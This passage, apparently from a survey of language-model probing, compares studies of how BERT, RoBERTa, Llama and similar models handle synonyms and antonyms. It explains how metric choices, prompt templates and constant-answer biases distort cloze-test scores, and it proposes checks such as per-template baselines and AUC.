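Jang and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind, which they called masked word retrieval. They took nouns, adjectives and adverbs that occur more than five times in SNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs, and kept those with synonyms or antonyms in ConceptNet. They put these words into six templates, three for synonyms ("X is a synonym of ___", "X is another form of ___" and "X is a rephrasing of ___") and three for antonyms ("X is an antonym of ___", "X is the opposite of ___" and "X is different from ___"). This gave them about 27,000 prompts, which they used to test two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

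Unlike most cloze tests, this one counts wrong answers. Each prompt comes with a list of wrong answers, and the hit rate HR@k is the share of the model's top k answers that are on the list, so lower is better. A weighted version gives more weight to answers with higher model confidence.

Across the models, the top answer was on the wrong-answer list for 41.9% of the antonym questions and only 1.4% of the synonym questions. Jang and colleagues concluded that the models lack knowledge of antonyms. They found that the errors occur mainly because the models often repeat the word in the question. BERT-large completed "tomorrow is the opposite of ___" with "tomorrow", and RoBERTa-large completed "demand is an antonym of ___" with "demand".

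The models often copied the word they were asked about in both kinds of question, but the published examples suggest that the metric penalises this only for antonyms. The wrong-answer list for "boy is an antonym of ___" includes "boy", "boys", "man" and "lad". For "boy is a synonym of ___", the list contains only "sister" and "girl". The examples for "learning" and "speaker" follow the same pattern. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gives another example from the same dataset, in which "demand" is listed as a wrong antonym for "demand".

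Suppose a model gives the same three answers, "boy", "man" and "girl", when asked for a synonym of "boy" and when asked for an antonym, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. On the synonym question, only "girl" is on the wrong-answer list, so HR@1 is 0, HR@3 is one third, and the weighted HR@3 is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. On the antonym question, "boy" and "man" are both on the list, so HR@1 is 1, HR@3 is two thirds, and the weighted HR@3 is 0.89. The model's answers don't depend on the relation, but its scores make it look good at synonyms and bad at antonyms.

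Jang and colleagues report how often each model copied, which allows an estimate of how much of the gap is due to this rule. The second row of the table gives the average of their figures over the six models, and the last two rows give the recalculated error rates. The calculation assumes that every copied word is on the list for antonym questions and on none of the lists for synonym questions, as in the examples.

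| Share of top answers | Synonym questions | Antonym questions |
|---|---|---|
| On the wrong-answer list | 1.4% | 41.9% |
| Copied from the prompt | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| Wrong, if copies count as errors for both | 38.9% | 41.9% |
| Wrong, if copies count as errors for neither | 1.4% | 4.7% |

The 40-point gap shrinks to about three points under either rule. Jang and colleagues have a reason for treating the two relations differently, since a word can't be its own antonym but is trivially its own synonym. Still, completing "boy is a synonym of ___" with "boy" is no evidence that a model knows any synonyms. The test shows that these models often copy, but it provides little evidence about which relation they know better.

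Results also varied widely between models. ALBERT-large copied the word in 76% of the synonym questions and 63% of the antonym questions, while RoBERTa-base did so in only 17% and 14%. Within the same family, larger models generally had higher error rates, which in this test may just mean they copied more.

A low error rate doesn't prove knowledge either, because the metric doesn't measure whether answers are right. A model that answered "the" to every question would have an error rate of zero. Truong and colleagues ran the same test on causal models and found wrong answers that weren't counted as errors. For "Finale is an antonym of ___", GPT-J, a causal model with 6 billion parameters, gave "last", "epiphany" and "finality" as its top three answers. None of these is an antonym of "finale", but they don't count as errors because none is on the wrong-answer list.

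Jang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training the encoders to judge whether a definition fitted a word, using about 150,000 dictionary definitions. They then reattached the original prediction head. BERT-large's error rate fell from 36.7% to 18.9%, and its copying rate fell from 40.3% to 19.6%. For RoBERTa-large, errors fell from 27.9% to 22.1% and copying from 33.8% to 25.2%. Since copying fell by more than errors in both models, less copying could explain the whole improvement. In the printed examples, the new answers are good, such as "supply" for "demand" and "today" for "tomorrow", but the error rate doesn't show how often the new answers were good.

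Copying may also account for part of the overlap that Kwon and colleagues found. The two BERT models copied the prompt word in about 37% of the synonym questions and 42% of the antonym questions. If they copied equally often in the other templates, and with the same words each time, copying would explain more than half of the 60% overlap, but the remainder would still be large. A tester can check this by recording how often the top answer repeats the subject, and by ranking the remaining words after removing that answer.

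### Counting right answers

Cao and colleagues counted correct answers and compared the models with people. They tested six relations between nouns: synonym, antonym, more general kind (robin to bird), more specific kind (bird to robin), part to whole (wall to building) and whole to part (building to wall). The models were BERT, RoBERTa and the causal model Llama 3, in two sizes each.

They started with word pairs from two existing collections, one of which draws partly on a study of word associations, and kept only nouns that are single tokens in all the models. They also used each synonym and antonym pair in reverse. Nine templates for each of 91 words gave 819 antonym prompts, and seven templates for each of 211 words gave 1,477 synonym prompts, out of 10,507 prompts in total. The blank comes last in every template so that they could test Llama on the same prompts as the masked models.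 Where a template needed "a" or "an" before the blank, they tried both and combined the predictions.

The answer key comes from WordNet, a database that links English words by their meanings, and any listed answer counts as correct. The models did much better on antonyms than on synonyms. If they had just been guessing among related words, they would have done better on synonyms, because the key lists an average of 3.0 synonyms for each word but only 1.1 antonyms.

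The main score is P@1, averaged over the templates for each word and then over the words. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored highest on antonymy, with 57%, and the best masked model was 8 points behind. On the other relations, the best scores were mostly around 30%. Four of the 48 human participants answered each prompt, and their most frequent answer was scored. Humans scored 90% on antonymy and between 54% and 75% on the other relations.

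People know the synonyms of common nouns, so when their most frequent answer doesn't match the answer key for a quarter or more of the prompts, the key or the prompts are probably at fault. Antonym questions are easier to score because there is usually one expected answer. All the participants gave only the same single word for 6.1% of the antonym prompts, compared with 2.4% of the synonym prompts. The questions must therefore account for some of the models' advantage on antonyms, but not all of it, because the models did far worse than people on synonyms.

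The averages also conceal large differences between templates. The table shows each model's P@1 with its best template for each relation.

| Model | Antonyms | Best antonym template | Synonyms | Best synonym template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52% | "it is not likely to be both a X and a ___" | 6% | "a X is also known as a ___" |
| BERT-large | 65% | "it is not likely to be both a X and a ___" | 14% | "a X is also known as a ___" |
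| RoBERTa-base | 56% | "a X is the opposite of a ___" | 13% | "a X is often referred to as a ___" |
| RoBERTa-large | 60% | "if something is a X, then it can not also be a ___" | 27% | "a X is also called a ___" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 86% | "the word X has an opposite meaning of the word ___" | 55% | "the word X means nearly the same as the word ___" |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 84% | "the word X has an opposite meaning of the word ___" | 65% | "the word X has a similar meaning as the word ___" |

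Choosing the best template after seeing the results raises every model's score, but not by enough to explain the gap between synonyms and antonyms. The Llama models did best when the prompt described the relation between two words. Three of the four masked models did best on antonyms with sentences that never use a word like "opposite". BERT's best template contains "both a X and a ___", another phrase in which antonyms often appear together.

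### The right word for the wrong reason

The antonym scores would be good evidence that the models understand the relation if antonyms came up only when the prompt asked for them. Cao and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' rankings of answers for the requested relation with their rankings of answers for each other relation. The maximum summary score is 30, one point for each ordered pair of relations. People scored 21.3, BERT-base 7.5 and the larger Llama 12.3.

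For each of the five relations other than antonymy, the masked models were more likely to rank antonyms too high than any other kind of wrong answer. The Llama models showed this tendency mildly, and mainly when the prompt asked for a synonym. For "an answer is similar to a ___", people most often gave "response", but five of the six models ranked "question" first and the larger Llama ranked it third.

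A model that returned the antonym of every noun, whatever the prompt, would score very well on the antonym questions. Some of the masked models' success on these questions probably comes from giving antonyms regardless of the prompt. The cross-graded scores from Kwon and colleagues also suggest this, because BERT-large's antonym score was only half a point higher with the antonym template than with the synonym template. By contrast, when BERT gets a capital right on LAMA, the same template produces different answers for different countries, and there is no need to check whether BERT would also name the capital in reply to some other question.

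For this reason, a P@1 score for antonyms should come with the share of synonym prompts for the same words that also produce the antonym. The difference between the two shows how much the model responds to the relation in the prompt. The same check works for synonyms, with antonym prompts as the comparison.

### Why the studies disagree

These details can reconcile the claim that masked models lack knowledge of antonyms with the claim that, of all relations, they perform best on antonymy.

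| | Kwon and colleagues | Jang and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | one per relation, "X and ___ are same" or "opposite" | three per relation, such as "X is an antonym of ___" | seven for synonyms, nine for antonyms |
| Source of the word pairs | ConceptNet | ConceptNet | two collections of related words, expanded with WordNet |
| Word classes | not restricted | nouns, adjectives, adverbs | nouns |
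| What the score counts | right answers | wrong answers | right answers |
| Relation with the better score | antonyms for BERT-large, nearly equal for BERT-base | synonyms | antonyms |

The studies disagree mostly because they used different metrics. In both studies that counted right answers, models did at least as well on antonyms as on synonyms. In the test by Kwon and colleagues, BERT-large's top answer was correct for 28.3% of the antonym prompts and 13.4% of the synonym prompts, although BERT-base was only one percentage point better on antonyms. Models did better on synonyms only in the study that counted wrong answers, and nearly all of that lead depends on how the metric treats copied words.

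The two claims are numerically compatible. If BERT-large copies the prompt word in 42% of the antonym questions, it can still be right in up to 58% of them. "Best relation" only means better than the other relations, and the best masked model was still wrong on about half of the antonym prompts that Cao and colleagues used.

Word class doesn't help explain the disagreement. Jang and colleagues found the highest error rate for nouns, at 35.1%, compared with 27.4% for adjectives and 11.8% for adverbs. If word class were the reason, the study that used only nouns should have found the weakest results for antonyms, but it found strong ones.

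The particular words probably matter more than their word class. ConceptNet's antonyms include loose contrasts, such as "speaker" and "microphone" or "boy" and "sister", and many nouns have no settled opposite. The 91 words that Cao and colleagues used for antonyms all come from pairs already recorded as opposites, and their answer key has barely more than one answer per word. Conventional pairs like "question" and "answer" will have appeared together many times in a model's training text. The frequency of the individual words seems to matter little, since its correlation with the scores was typically below 0.3.

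The two studies also use different templates. The prompts that ask for "an antonym of" use a technical term that is rare outside dictionaries and language lessons, so the model may have little useful information except the subject. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-large also copied the subject with "is the opposite of", the template that worked best for RoBERTa-base in the other study. No one has tested both sets of words with both sets of templates, which would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the templates.

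*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the difference between the relations extends to models newer than BERT. It tested ModernBERT, the masked diffusion model LLaDA and the causal model LLaMA, and found that language models still do poorly on synonymy. Part of the reason may be that it excluded the easy pairs, which share a root. On antonymy, a simpler baseline that gives each word one fixed vector did better than all three models. The paper's explanation is that antonymy links particular words as well as meanings. For example, the usual opposite of "hot" is "cold", not "chilly", though "chilly" also describes a low temperature. If so, a model can learn antonyms largely as pairs of words, as it learns set phrases, and a high score on them needn't mean it has learned opposition in general.

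### Hiding the linking word

Talmor and colleagues' Antonym Negation task puts both words of a pair in the prompt, so a model can't gain points by producing antonyms. The model chooses between "not" and "really" in sentences such as "It was ___ hot, it was really cold".

Talmor and colleagues took synonym and antonym pairs from ConceptNet and WordNet and kept those that occur often in Google's collection of digitised books. The pairs include nouns, adjectives and verbs. Half of the examples are synonyms and half are antonyms, with 4,000 for training and 500 for evaluation. In the zero-shot test, they compared the scores of the two candidate words and ignored the rest of the vocabulary.

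Besides avoiding the problem of several good answers, this design prevents the model from answering by repeating the subject, because the subject isn't a candidate. The two relations are also equally common, so a preference for one gives no advantage.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52% |
| BERT-large | 51% |
| BERT with whole-word masking | 57% |
| RoBERTa-base | 57% |
| RoBERTa-large | 75% |
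| Baseline without pretraining | 47% |
| Guessing | 50% |
| People | 90% |

BERT with whole-word masking was trained to restore all the tokens of a hidden word at once. The human figure comes from two members of the research team, so it only roughly indicates how well people would do.

With 500 questions, a model that guessed at random would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of attempts. The ordinary BERT models are within that range, the two models at 57% are slightly above it, and only RoBERTa-large is far above it. RoBERTa's much larger training text may have helped RoBERTa-large, but it can't fully explain the high score, because RoBERTa-base had the same advantage and scored only 57%.

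BERT-large's 51% could come from random-looking answers or from choosing the same word nearly every time, since always answering "not" would score exactly 50%. The template might encourage a one-sided answer, because "really" already appears later in the sentence and a model that tends to copy visible words might favour it. A tester needs to report accuracy separately for synonym and antonym pairs to tell these cases apart.

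A failure on this task is also harder to interpret than a failure to produce an antonym. The task requires information about both how the two words are related and how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence, and Talmor and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were largely insensitive to negation. BERT-large might represent "hot" and "cold" as opposites but not link that relation to "not". Its accuracy rose to as much as 82% after Talmor and colleagues trained the prediction head on examples, so the zero-shot score isn't an upper limit on how well it can do the task.

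A success such as RoBERTa-large's 75% is more informative than a failure, because it is hard to explain by copying or a habit of producing antonyms. It means the model's choice between the two linking words depends on the pair. But this ability may depend on having seen the pairs before, since the selection favoured common ones. Testing rare pairs would show whether it extends to them.

The test by Cao and colleagues shows that BERT-large can often supply the opposite of a common noun. But when the model is given two related words, its choice of linking word doesn't show whether their meanings are similar or opposite. These results are compatible because producing a word's usual partner and judging how two words are related are different abilities. A test with "antonym" in its name could measure either.

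### Reading the relation from the model's vectors

A cloze prompt shows only the knowledge that appears in a model's answer, but the model's internal vectors may contain more. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for this knowledge in the internal vectors of three causal models: Pythia with 70 million parameters, GPT-2 with 124 million and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

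They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonym, antonym, general to specific term, and specific to general term) and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the model's vectors over all the tokens in each sentence. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier, often called a probe, to predict the relation from this average. Such a probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the vector. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs, so the probe couldn't succeed by remembering words.

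The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer. A probe that guessed evenly among the five categories would be right 20% of the time.

| Relation | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Antonymy was the easiest relation to read in all three models, and synonymy was the hardest. Cao and colleagues found the same order with cloze prompts, although here the models didn't have to produce either word.

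Diera and Scherp also measured cosine similarity, which failed to separate the relations. In the middle layers, synonyms and antonyms had almost identical values, and only Llama showed a slight difference again at the last layer. Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors for a synonym pair and an antonym pair are (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1). Their cosine is 199 divided by 201, or 0.99, because the large shared numbers dominate the calculation. A probe that uses only the third number can still separate the pairs perfectly. Diera and Scherp also rescaled every entry before training the probe, which stops the large shared values from outweighing the small ones.

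The two results aren't quite comparable, because the cosine measurement excluded the neutral sentences. Even so, similar vectors don't prove that a model has lost the distinction between synonyms and antonyms. The distributional explanation is right that both relations place words close together, but there can still be a small, consistent difference between them.

The 98% for Llama may overstate how well the model represents opposition. WordNet's antonyms include pairs like "happy" and "unhappy", which a probe could recognise from the prefix, and the filters that Diera and Scherp list wouldn't remove them. The probe's accuracy also depends partly on the sentence. Averaged over layers and relations, its accuracy on Llama fell from 72% to 47% with a new neutral sentence, though it stayed high at the best layer.

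To test whether the probe was using specific parts of the vectors, they broke Llama's vectors down into many simpler components and selected the few that mattered most for each relation. When they added the antonymy components to the vectors of unrelated pairs, the share that the probe labelled as antonyms rose by 79 percentage points. Removing these components from antonym pairs changed the probe's answer in 62% of cases. For synonyms, the corresponding figures were 66 points and 24%, which suggests that the models spread information about synonymy over more components. The experiments didn't test whether these changes would affect the words that Llama predicts.

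Models can be much less accurate when asked about synonyms and antonyms than a probe is when classifying word pairs from the models' vectors. Truong and colleagues asked causal models whether pairs of words were synonyms or antonyms, a test where guessing gives 50%. GPT-J was right 49% of the time and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 50%. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, reached 69%, and 78% when the prompt also explained the two terms. The word pairs and models differ from those in the probing study, but GPT-3 is more than a thousand times the size of the GPT-2 in which a simple probe could identify most antonyms. GPT-3 may therefore have failed more because it didn't use the information to answer the question than because it lacked it.

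This is less certain for masked models. Diera and Scherp tested none and warn that such models may represent these relations differently. The evidence from older masked models is mixed. When Jang and colleagues trained a classifier on fixed vectors, it did only slightly better than chance with BERT but reached about 70% with RoBERTa.

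## When the model gives the same answer to every input

On a balanced two-word task such as Antonym Negation, a model scores about 50% if it always gives the same answer, and also if its answers are unrelated to the question. A model that always gives the same answer may still respond to the subject in the right way, but too weakly to overcome its preference for one word in every sentence. Accuracy is about the same in both cases, so a tester has to look at the answers and at the scores the model gives each word.

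### Answers that never change

Talmor and colleagues describe two cases in which a model gave the same answer to every input. In the age comparison with years instead of ages, RoBERTa-large answered "older" for every pair. The other case is from the Always-Never task, where the model chooses among "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" to complete statements such as "A chicken ___ has horns". Paid online workers supplied the correct answers. For the template "A dish with X ___ contains Y", where X and Y are foods, the model always answered "sometimes". This was right 75% of the time, the highest accuracy among the six templates in the error analysis.

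These answers come from BERT with whole-word masking, almost certainly after Talmor and colleagues had trained its prediction head, because its accuracy on the six templates ranges from 30% to 75% and its zero-shot accuracy on the whole task was 10%. So training doesn't necessarily remove constant answers. It may even have encouraged this one, because "sometimes" is the most common correct answer. "Often" and "rarely" made up less than 1% of the predictions, although they were correct for 19% of the training examples.

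The zero-shot errors on Always-Never look different. BERT-large scored 22%, and the other four models scored between 10% and 15%. Guessing would give 20%. Always answering "sometimes" would give 35.5%, so that was probably not the models' usual answer. They may have favored "rarely" or "often", which are right for only about 10% and 7% of the statements, or they may have given varied answers that were wrong for some other reason. Talmor and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may play a role. People seldom write down what everyone knows, so a model's training text will rarely mention that a rhinoceros has no fur.

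Newer and larger models did little better. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran the oLMpics tasks on 29 models from eight families in *Life after BERT*. In their main results, only a version of ALBERT beat the majority baseline on Always-Never, scoring 37.9% against the baseline's 36.1%.

A model can also give the same answer when the tester changes the wording instead of the subject. Another version of ALBERT completed both "An ant is a ___" and "An ant is not a ___" with "vegetable". Adding "not" changed its prediction in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 33% for RoBERTa-large. These percentages fit a set of just 18 sentences, with one changed answer for ALBERT and six for RoBERTa-large. Still, the pattern resembles the overlap that Kwon and colleagues found between synonym and antonym prompts.

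### One answer far ahead of the others

More often, one answer is very common without being constant. When Kwon and colleagues asked BERT what things are made of, "wood" was among the ten highest-ranked words for most of the 100 subjects they examined, and "metal" and "glass" were there for more than 70%. This relation also had the highest hits@10, with the correct answer in the top ten more than half of the time. A fixed list of ten common materials might have done nearly as well, though Kwon and colleagues point out that such a list fails for a subject like butter. These figures show a strong bias but not a constant answer, because a word can be in every top ten without ever coming first.

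In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) found a case where BERT's answers were closer to constant. They tested whether BERT distinguishes properties that all members of a group have from properties that only some have. They used prompts such as "___ bananas are healthy", where people had chosen "all" or "most", and "___ apples are red", where they had mostly chosen "some". In the "all" group, BERT ranked "the" first for 85.7% of the 788 prompts, with an average probability of 0.63. "The bananas are healthy" is correct English, but the answer doesn't show whether BERT makes the distinction, and it left the words of interest with probabilities close to zero.

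A bias can also depend on a single word in the input, and an overall score can hide it. RoBERTa-large scored 84% when Talmor and colleagues tested it on which of two objects is larger. In their published examples, it correctly predicted that a nail, a pen and a laptop are smaller than the sun, but it also predicted that a table, a house, an airplane and a city are larger. It usually predicted "larger" when the sun was either of the two objects in the sentence.

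### Biases that follow the language of the prompt

Testers can see these biases by asking a multilingual model for the same facts in several languages. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, translated LAMA into 53 languages and tested mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The model had to choose among the answers that occur for each relation. The table shows its two most common answers to two templates, translated into English, and how many times it gave each.

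| Language of the prompt | "X was created in ___" | "X has the position of ___" |
|---|---|---|
| English | Japan (170), Italy (56) | bishop (468), God (68) |
| German | Germany (217), Japan (70) | economist (261), councillor (108) |
| Italian | Italy (167), Japan (92) | pastor (289), pope (138) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172), Italy (50) | mayor (400), bishop (276) |

The facts are the same in every row, so the differences come from the language. LAMA has at most 1,000 facts per relation, so "bishop" made up at least 47% of the English answers about positions, and "mayor" and "bishop" together at least two thirds of the Dutch answers.

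The model had learned some of the facts it got wrong in English. When Kassner and colleagues took the answer that most languages agreed on, accuracy rose from 35.0% with English prompts alone to 41.1%, compared with 38.5% for the English-only BERT. They attribute part of the gain to the removal of language-specific biases. The vote could only correct an English error if the model gave the right answer in several other languages.

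A bias can also raise a score. In *DLAMA*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) looked at mBERT's answers about people's religions in the same translated benchmark. The most common answer was Christianity with Armenian prompts, Buddhism with Thai and Korean ones, and Hinduism with Tamil ones. "Islam" is the correct answer for 53.7% of the English items, so a model biased towards Islam will do well. With Russian prompts, mBERT scored 54.6%, about what a model would get by answering "Islam" every time, although the set of items differs somewhat between languages. Keleg and Magdy conclude that a good score here could come from knowledge or from a bias that happens to match the correct answers.

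One solution is a benchmark in which each relation has two groups of facts with different typical answers, such as facts about Arab and Western countries. For the original language of films and other works, BERT-base was right about 88.9% of the Western works. That score is weak evidence of knowledge, because the model also answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab works and was right about only 36.1% of them. An Arabic BERT made the opposite mistake and answered "Arabic" for 30.8% of the Western works. For countries of origin, BERT-base leaned towards "Japan" in both groups, as did mBERT with English prompts.

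Other relations showed no such bias. When the models got a person's native language wrong, they usually still named one that fitted the part of the world the person came from. The subject therefore affected even these wrong answers.

### What happens when the correct answers are evenly spread

Testers can use WIKI-UNI, the balanced version of LAMA, to measure how much of this goes unnoticed on an ordinary benchmark. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built it from Wikidata in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA and about as many facts, but within each relation, every answer is correct for the same number of facts. They tested BERT-large on both. The table shows the share of items covered by the most common correct answers and by the model's most common predictions, averaged over the relations.

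| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Most common correct answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Most common prediction | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The correct answers differ greatly between the two tests, but the predictions hardly change. On LAMA, it is easy to overlook that the predictions are concentrated on a few words, because the correct answers are almost as concentrated. On WIKI-UNI, the five most common predictions cover 52.2% of the items, but no five words are the correct answers for more than 7.8%. The model therefore gets at least 44% of the items wrong by giving one of these five answers.

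The same figures also show that the model doesn't just repeat itself. Always giving one answer would score 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, while BERT-large scored 16.5%. At least 8.7 of those 16.5 points must come from the 47.8% of items where its answer wasn't one of its five most common predictions. It was right on between about 18% and 34% of those items, depending on how often the five common predictions were right.

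The drop from 30.4% to 16.5% probably overstates the effect of the bias, because WIKI-UNI also makes the facts harder. It gives every answer the same number of facts, so it replaces many facts about places like London with facts about less famous places. Models tend to know less about these, as Christoph and colleagues found for causal models.

### The prompt without its subject

If the predictions don't change with the correct answers, they may depend on the template instead. To check, a tester can replace the subject with a mask token, as in "___ was born in ___", and look at the model's predictions for the second blank, which form the prompt-only distribution. Because this prompt names no subject, any answer the distribution favours must come from the template, the head or the frequency of the words.

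Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, did this with BERT-base and the LAMA template "X is affiliated with the ___ religion". With no subject, the model gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answered "Christian" when the subject was Albanians or Afghanistan. When Xu and colleagues subtracted the template's influence, the answers became "Muslim" and "Islam". The same correction changed the model's answers for the ice hockey players Vladislav Tretiak and Tuukka Rask from "midfielder" and "forward" to "goaltender". These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a bias can hide a correct answer that the model is able to give.

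Cao, Lin and colleagues compared the prompt-only distribution with the predictions on WIKI-UNI using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. They concluded that the model mostly guesses from the template and is guided only moderately by the subject, and that good scores on LAMA come mainly from templates whose bias happens to match the benchmark's answers.

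Xu and colleagues give a reason to doubt the stronger part of this conclusion. They found that always giving the top answer from the prompt-only distribution scored 5.2% on LAMA with its handwritten templates, while BERT-base scored 37.1% when choosing from lists of suitable answers. The template's top answer is usually not the benchmark's most common one, which would have scored around 22%. A lucky match between the top answer and the benchmark therefore explains little of BERT-base's score, though the lower-ranked answers in the prompt-only distribution may also help. The concern is more serious for tuned templates. With OptiPrompt, which tunes the template on training facts, the prompt-only answer scored 16.5%.

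*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also finds a weaker effect for handwritten templates. For each fact, it compares the rank of the correct answer with and without the subject in the prompt. The correlation between these ranks was 0.26 for handwritten templates and 0.43 for templates optimized with P-tuning.

The two correlations are compatible because they measure different things. Cao, Lin and colleagues compared the overall mix of answers for a relation, while Wang and colleagues tracked the correct answer for each subject. A template can largely determine which words a model uses most while the subject still strongly affects how high the correct word ranks. The choice of model may also have contributed to the difference. Cao, Lin and colleagues used BERT-large, in which Xu and colleagues found more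 bias, while Wang and colleagues used BERT-base.

Wang and colleagues measured the strength of the bias with entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over the ten highest-ranked words w

Here p(w) is the word's share of the probability among those ten. H ranges from 0, when one word has all the probability, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. For handwritten templates, H averaged 2.08 over the 41 relations, which corresponds to an even split among about eight words. For P-tuning, it averaged 1.75, or about six words. By this measure, the 90% for "Christian" is extreme for LAMA's templates.

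An even distribution is arguably not the ideal that both groups take it to be, because some answers really are more common than others. Someone guessing a stranger's religion, for example, would do best to choose a common one. An uneven prompt-only distribution is only a problem if information about the subject can't override it. A sentence with two blanks is also an unusual input, and the prediction for the second blank may partly reflect how the model handles the first. Xu and colleagues mention "N/A" and an empty string as other replacements for the subject. If these lead to the same top answer, the tester can be more confident that the template causes it.

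Sometimes the tester can find the model's default answer by deleting a word from the prompt. *GeoMLAMA* (2022) tests what multilingual models know about customs in different countries, with prompts such as "In traditional Kenyan weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ___". Without the country word, here "Kenyan", most models often gave answers that fitted India and seldom gave ones that fitted the United States, so a tester who assumed an American default would have looked for the wrong bias.

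### How a fixed lead hides the model's response to the subject

The formula for a word's score, s(w) = z · e(w) + b(w), explains how a constant answer can arise. Only z depends on the sentence. Suppose the model has to choose between two words, A and B. For item i, it chooses A if the difference between their scores is positive:

dᵢ = zᵢ · (e(A) − e(B)) + b(A) − b(B)

Let z̄ be the average of zᵢ over all the items in the template. The difference then splits into two parts:

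dᵢ = c + vᵢ

c = z̄ · (e(A) − e(B)) + b(A) − b(B)

vᵢ = (zᵢ − z̄) · (e(A) − e(B))

The offset c is the same for every item. It includes the word biases, the vector β that the head adds in every sentence, and the average effect of the template. The term vᵢ varies with the subject and averages zero over the items. If c is positive and larger in magnitude than the most negative vᵢ, every dᵢ is positive and the model always answers A, even if vᵢ has the correct sign for every item.

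Models may be especially prone to this when choosing between opposites. Words like "older" and "younger" tend to have similar vectors, so e(A) − e(B) is short. This shrinks vᵢ but not the difference between the word biases, b(A) − b(B). A small bias in favour of "older", like the one Talmor and colleagues noticed in neutral contexts, could then decide every item.

In this example with invented numbers, two models compare ages in six sentences. "Older" is correct in three sentences and "younger" in the other three. The difference d is the score of "older" minus the score of "younger". The offset is 2.0 for both models.

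| Correct answer | Model 1: d | Model 1: probability of "older" | Model 2: d |
|---|---|---|---|
| older | 2.9 | 95% | 2.9 |
| older | 2.6 | 93% | 1.7 |
| older | 2.4 | 92% | 1.1 |
| younger | 1.7 | 85% | 2.6 |
| younger | 1.3 | 79% | 2.4 |
| younger | 1.1 | 75% | 1.3 |

Both models answer "older" for all six sentences and score 50%. But in Model 1, every sentence where "older" is correct has a higher d than every sentence where "younger" is correct. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.0 would make all six of Model 1's answers right, while no cut-off would do this for Model 2.

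The AUC, or area under the curve, measures this difference. It compares every item where A is correct with every item where B is correct, and is the share of these pairs in which the first item has the higher d, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 if they carry no information about the answer. Model 1 orders all nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1, and Model 2 orders four correctly, for an AUC of 0.44. The offset does not affect the AUC because it cancels when one d is subtracted from another.

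A constant answer therefore neither proves that a model lacks the information nor suggests that it has hidden knowledge. In the study by Apidianaki and Garí Soler, BERT-base mostly ignored the difference between "all" and "some" even when the comparison excluded "the". Where both words were in its top ten, it ranked "all" above "some" for 56% of the prompts in the "all" group and about 66% in the other group. If the offset were hiding knowledge, BERT-base should have preferred "all" more often in the group where that word was correct. Instead, its preference broadly followed how common the two words are in general text.

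### Checking for a constant answer

The simplest check is to count, for each template, how often the model ranks each word first and how often that word is the correct answer. On WIKI-UNI, the most common prediction makes up 27.1% of predictions, while the most common correct answer makes up only 1.7% of correct answers. When there are only two candidates, calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer also shows whether the model favors one answer regardless of the input.

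The majority baseline should also be calculated separately for each template. In the Always-Never task, the model scored 75% on the template about dishes by answering "sometimes" every time, so the baseline for that template is at least 75%. Always answering "sometimes" scores about 35% over the whole task, and comparing the model's 75% with that figure would make it look like a success.

Removing the subject from the prompt helps to find the cause of a constant answer. In a two-word choice, the value of d without a subject is a rough estimate of the offset. If it is much larger than the spread of d across the subjects, the model will give the same answer for nearly all of them. If the model gives the same answer for every subject but favours a different word without one, something the subjects have in common may be the cause. For example, when the prompts use years in place of ages, the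 numbers may push RoBERTa-large towards "older".

The AUC shows whether the scores contain information that the answers don't. Testers can calculate d from the log probabilities of the two words, even if "the" takes most of the probability, because the softmax divides both words' exponentiated scores by the same total. They should calculate the AUC separately for each template, since templates can have different offsets. With more than two candidates, they can calculate it for one candidate at a time, comparing the items where that word is correct with the items where it isn't.

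Small differences from 0.5 mean little. With 250 items in each group, a model whose scores contain no relevant information will have an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores change with the question but in the wrong direction, as RoBERTa-large's did for birth years in the range of human ages. A high AUC shows that the scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't show how. If the items allow a shortcut, such as pairing the smaller number with "younger", a model that uses it can get a high AUC, just as it can get high accuracy.

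All these checks assume that the prompt is otherwise sound. A missing full stop can be enough to ruin the answers of some models.

### Nine models with two scores

Published results seldom include individual predictions, but the scores sometimes suggest that a model gave a constant answer. In Lialin and colleagues' version of the Age Comparison task, one of the two answers is correct for 50.6% of the items and the other for 49.4%. A model that always gives the same answer must get one of these two scores, and nine of the 29 models got one of them.

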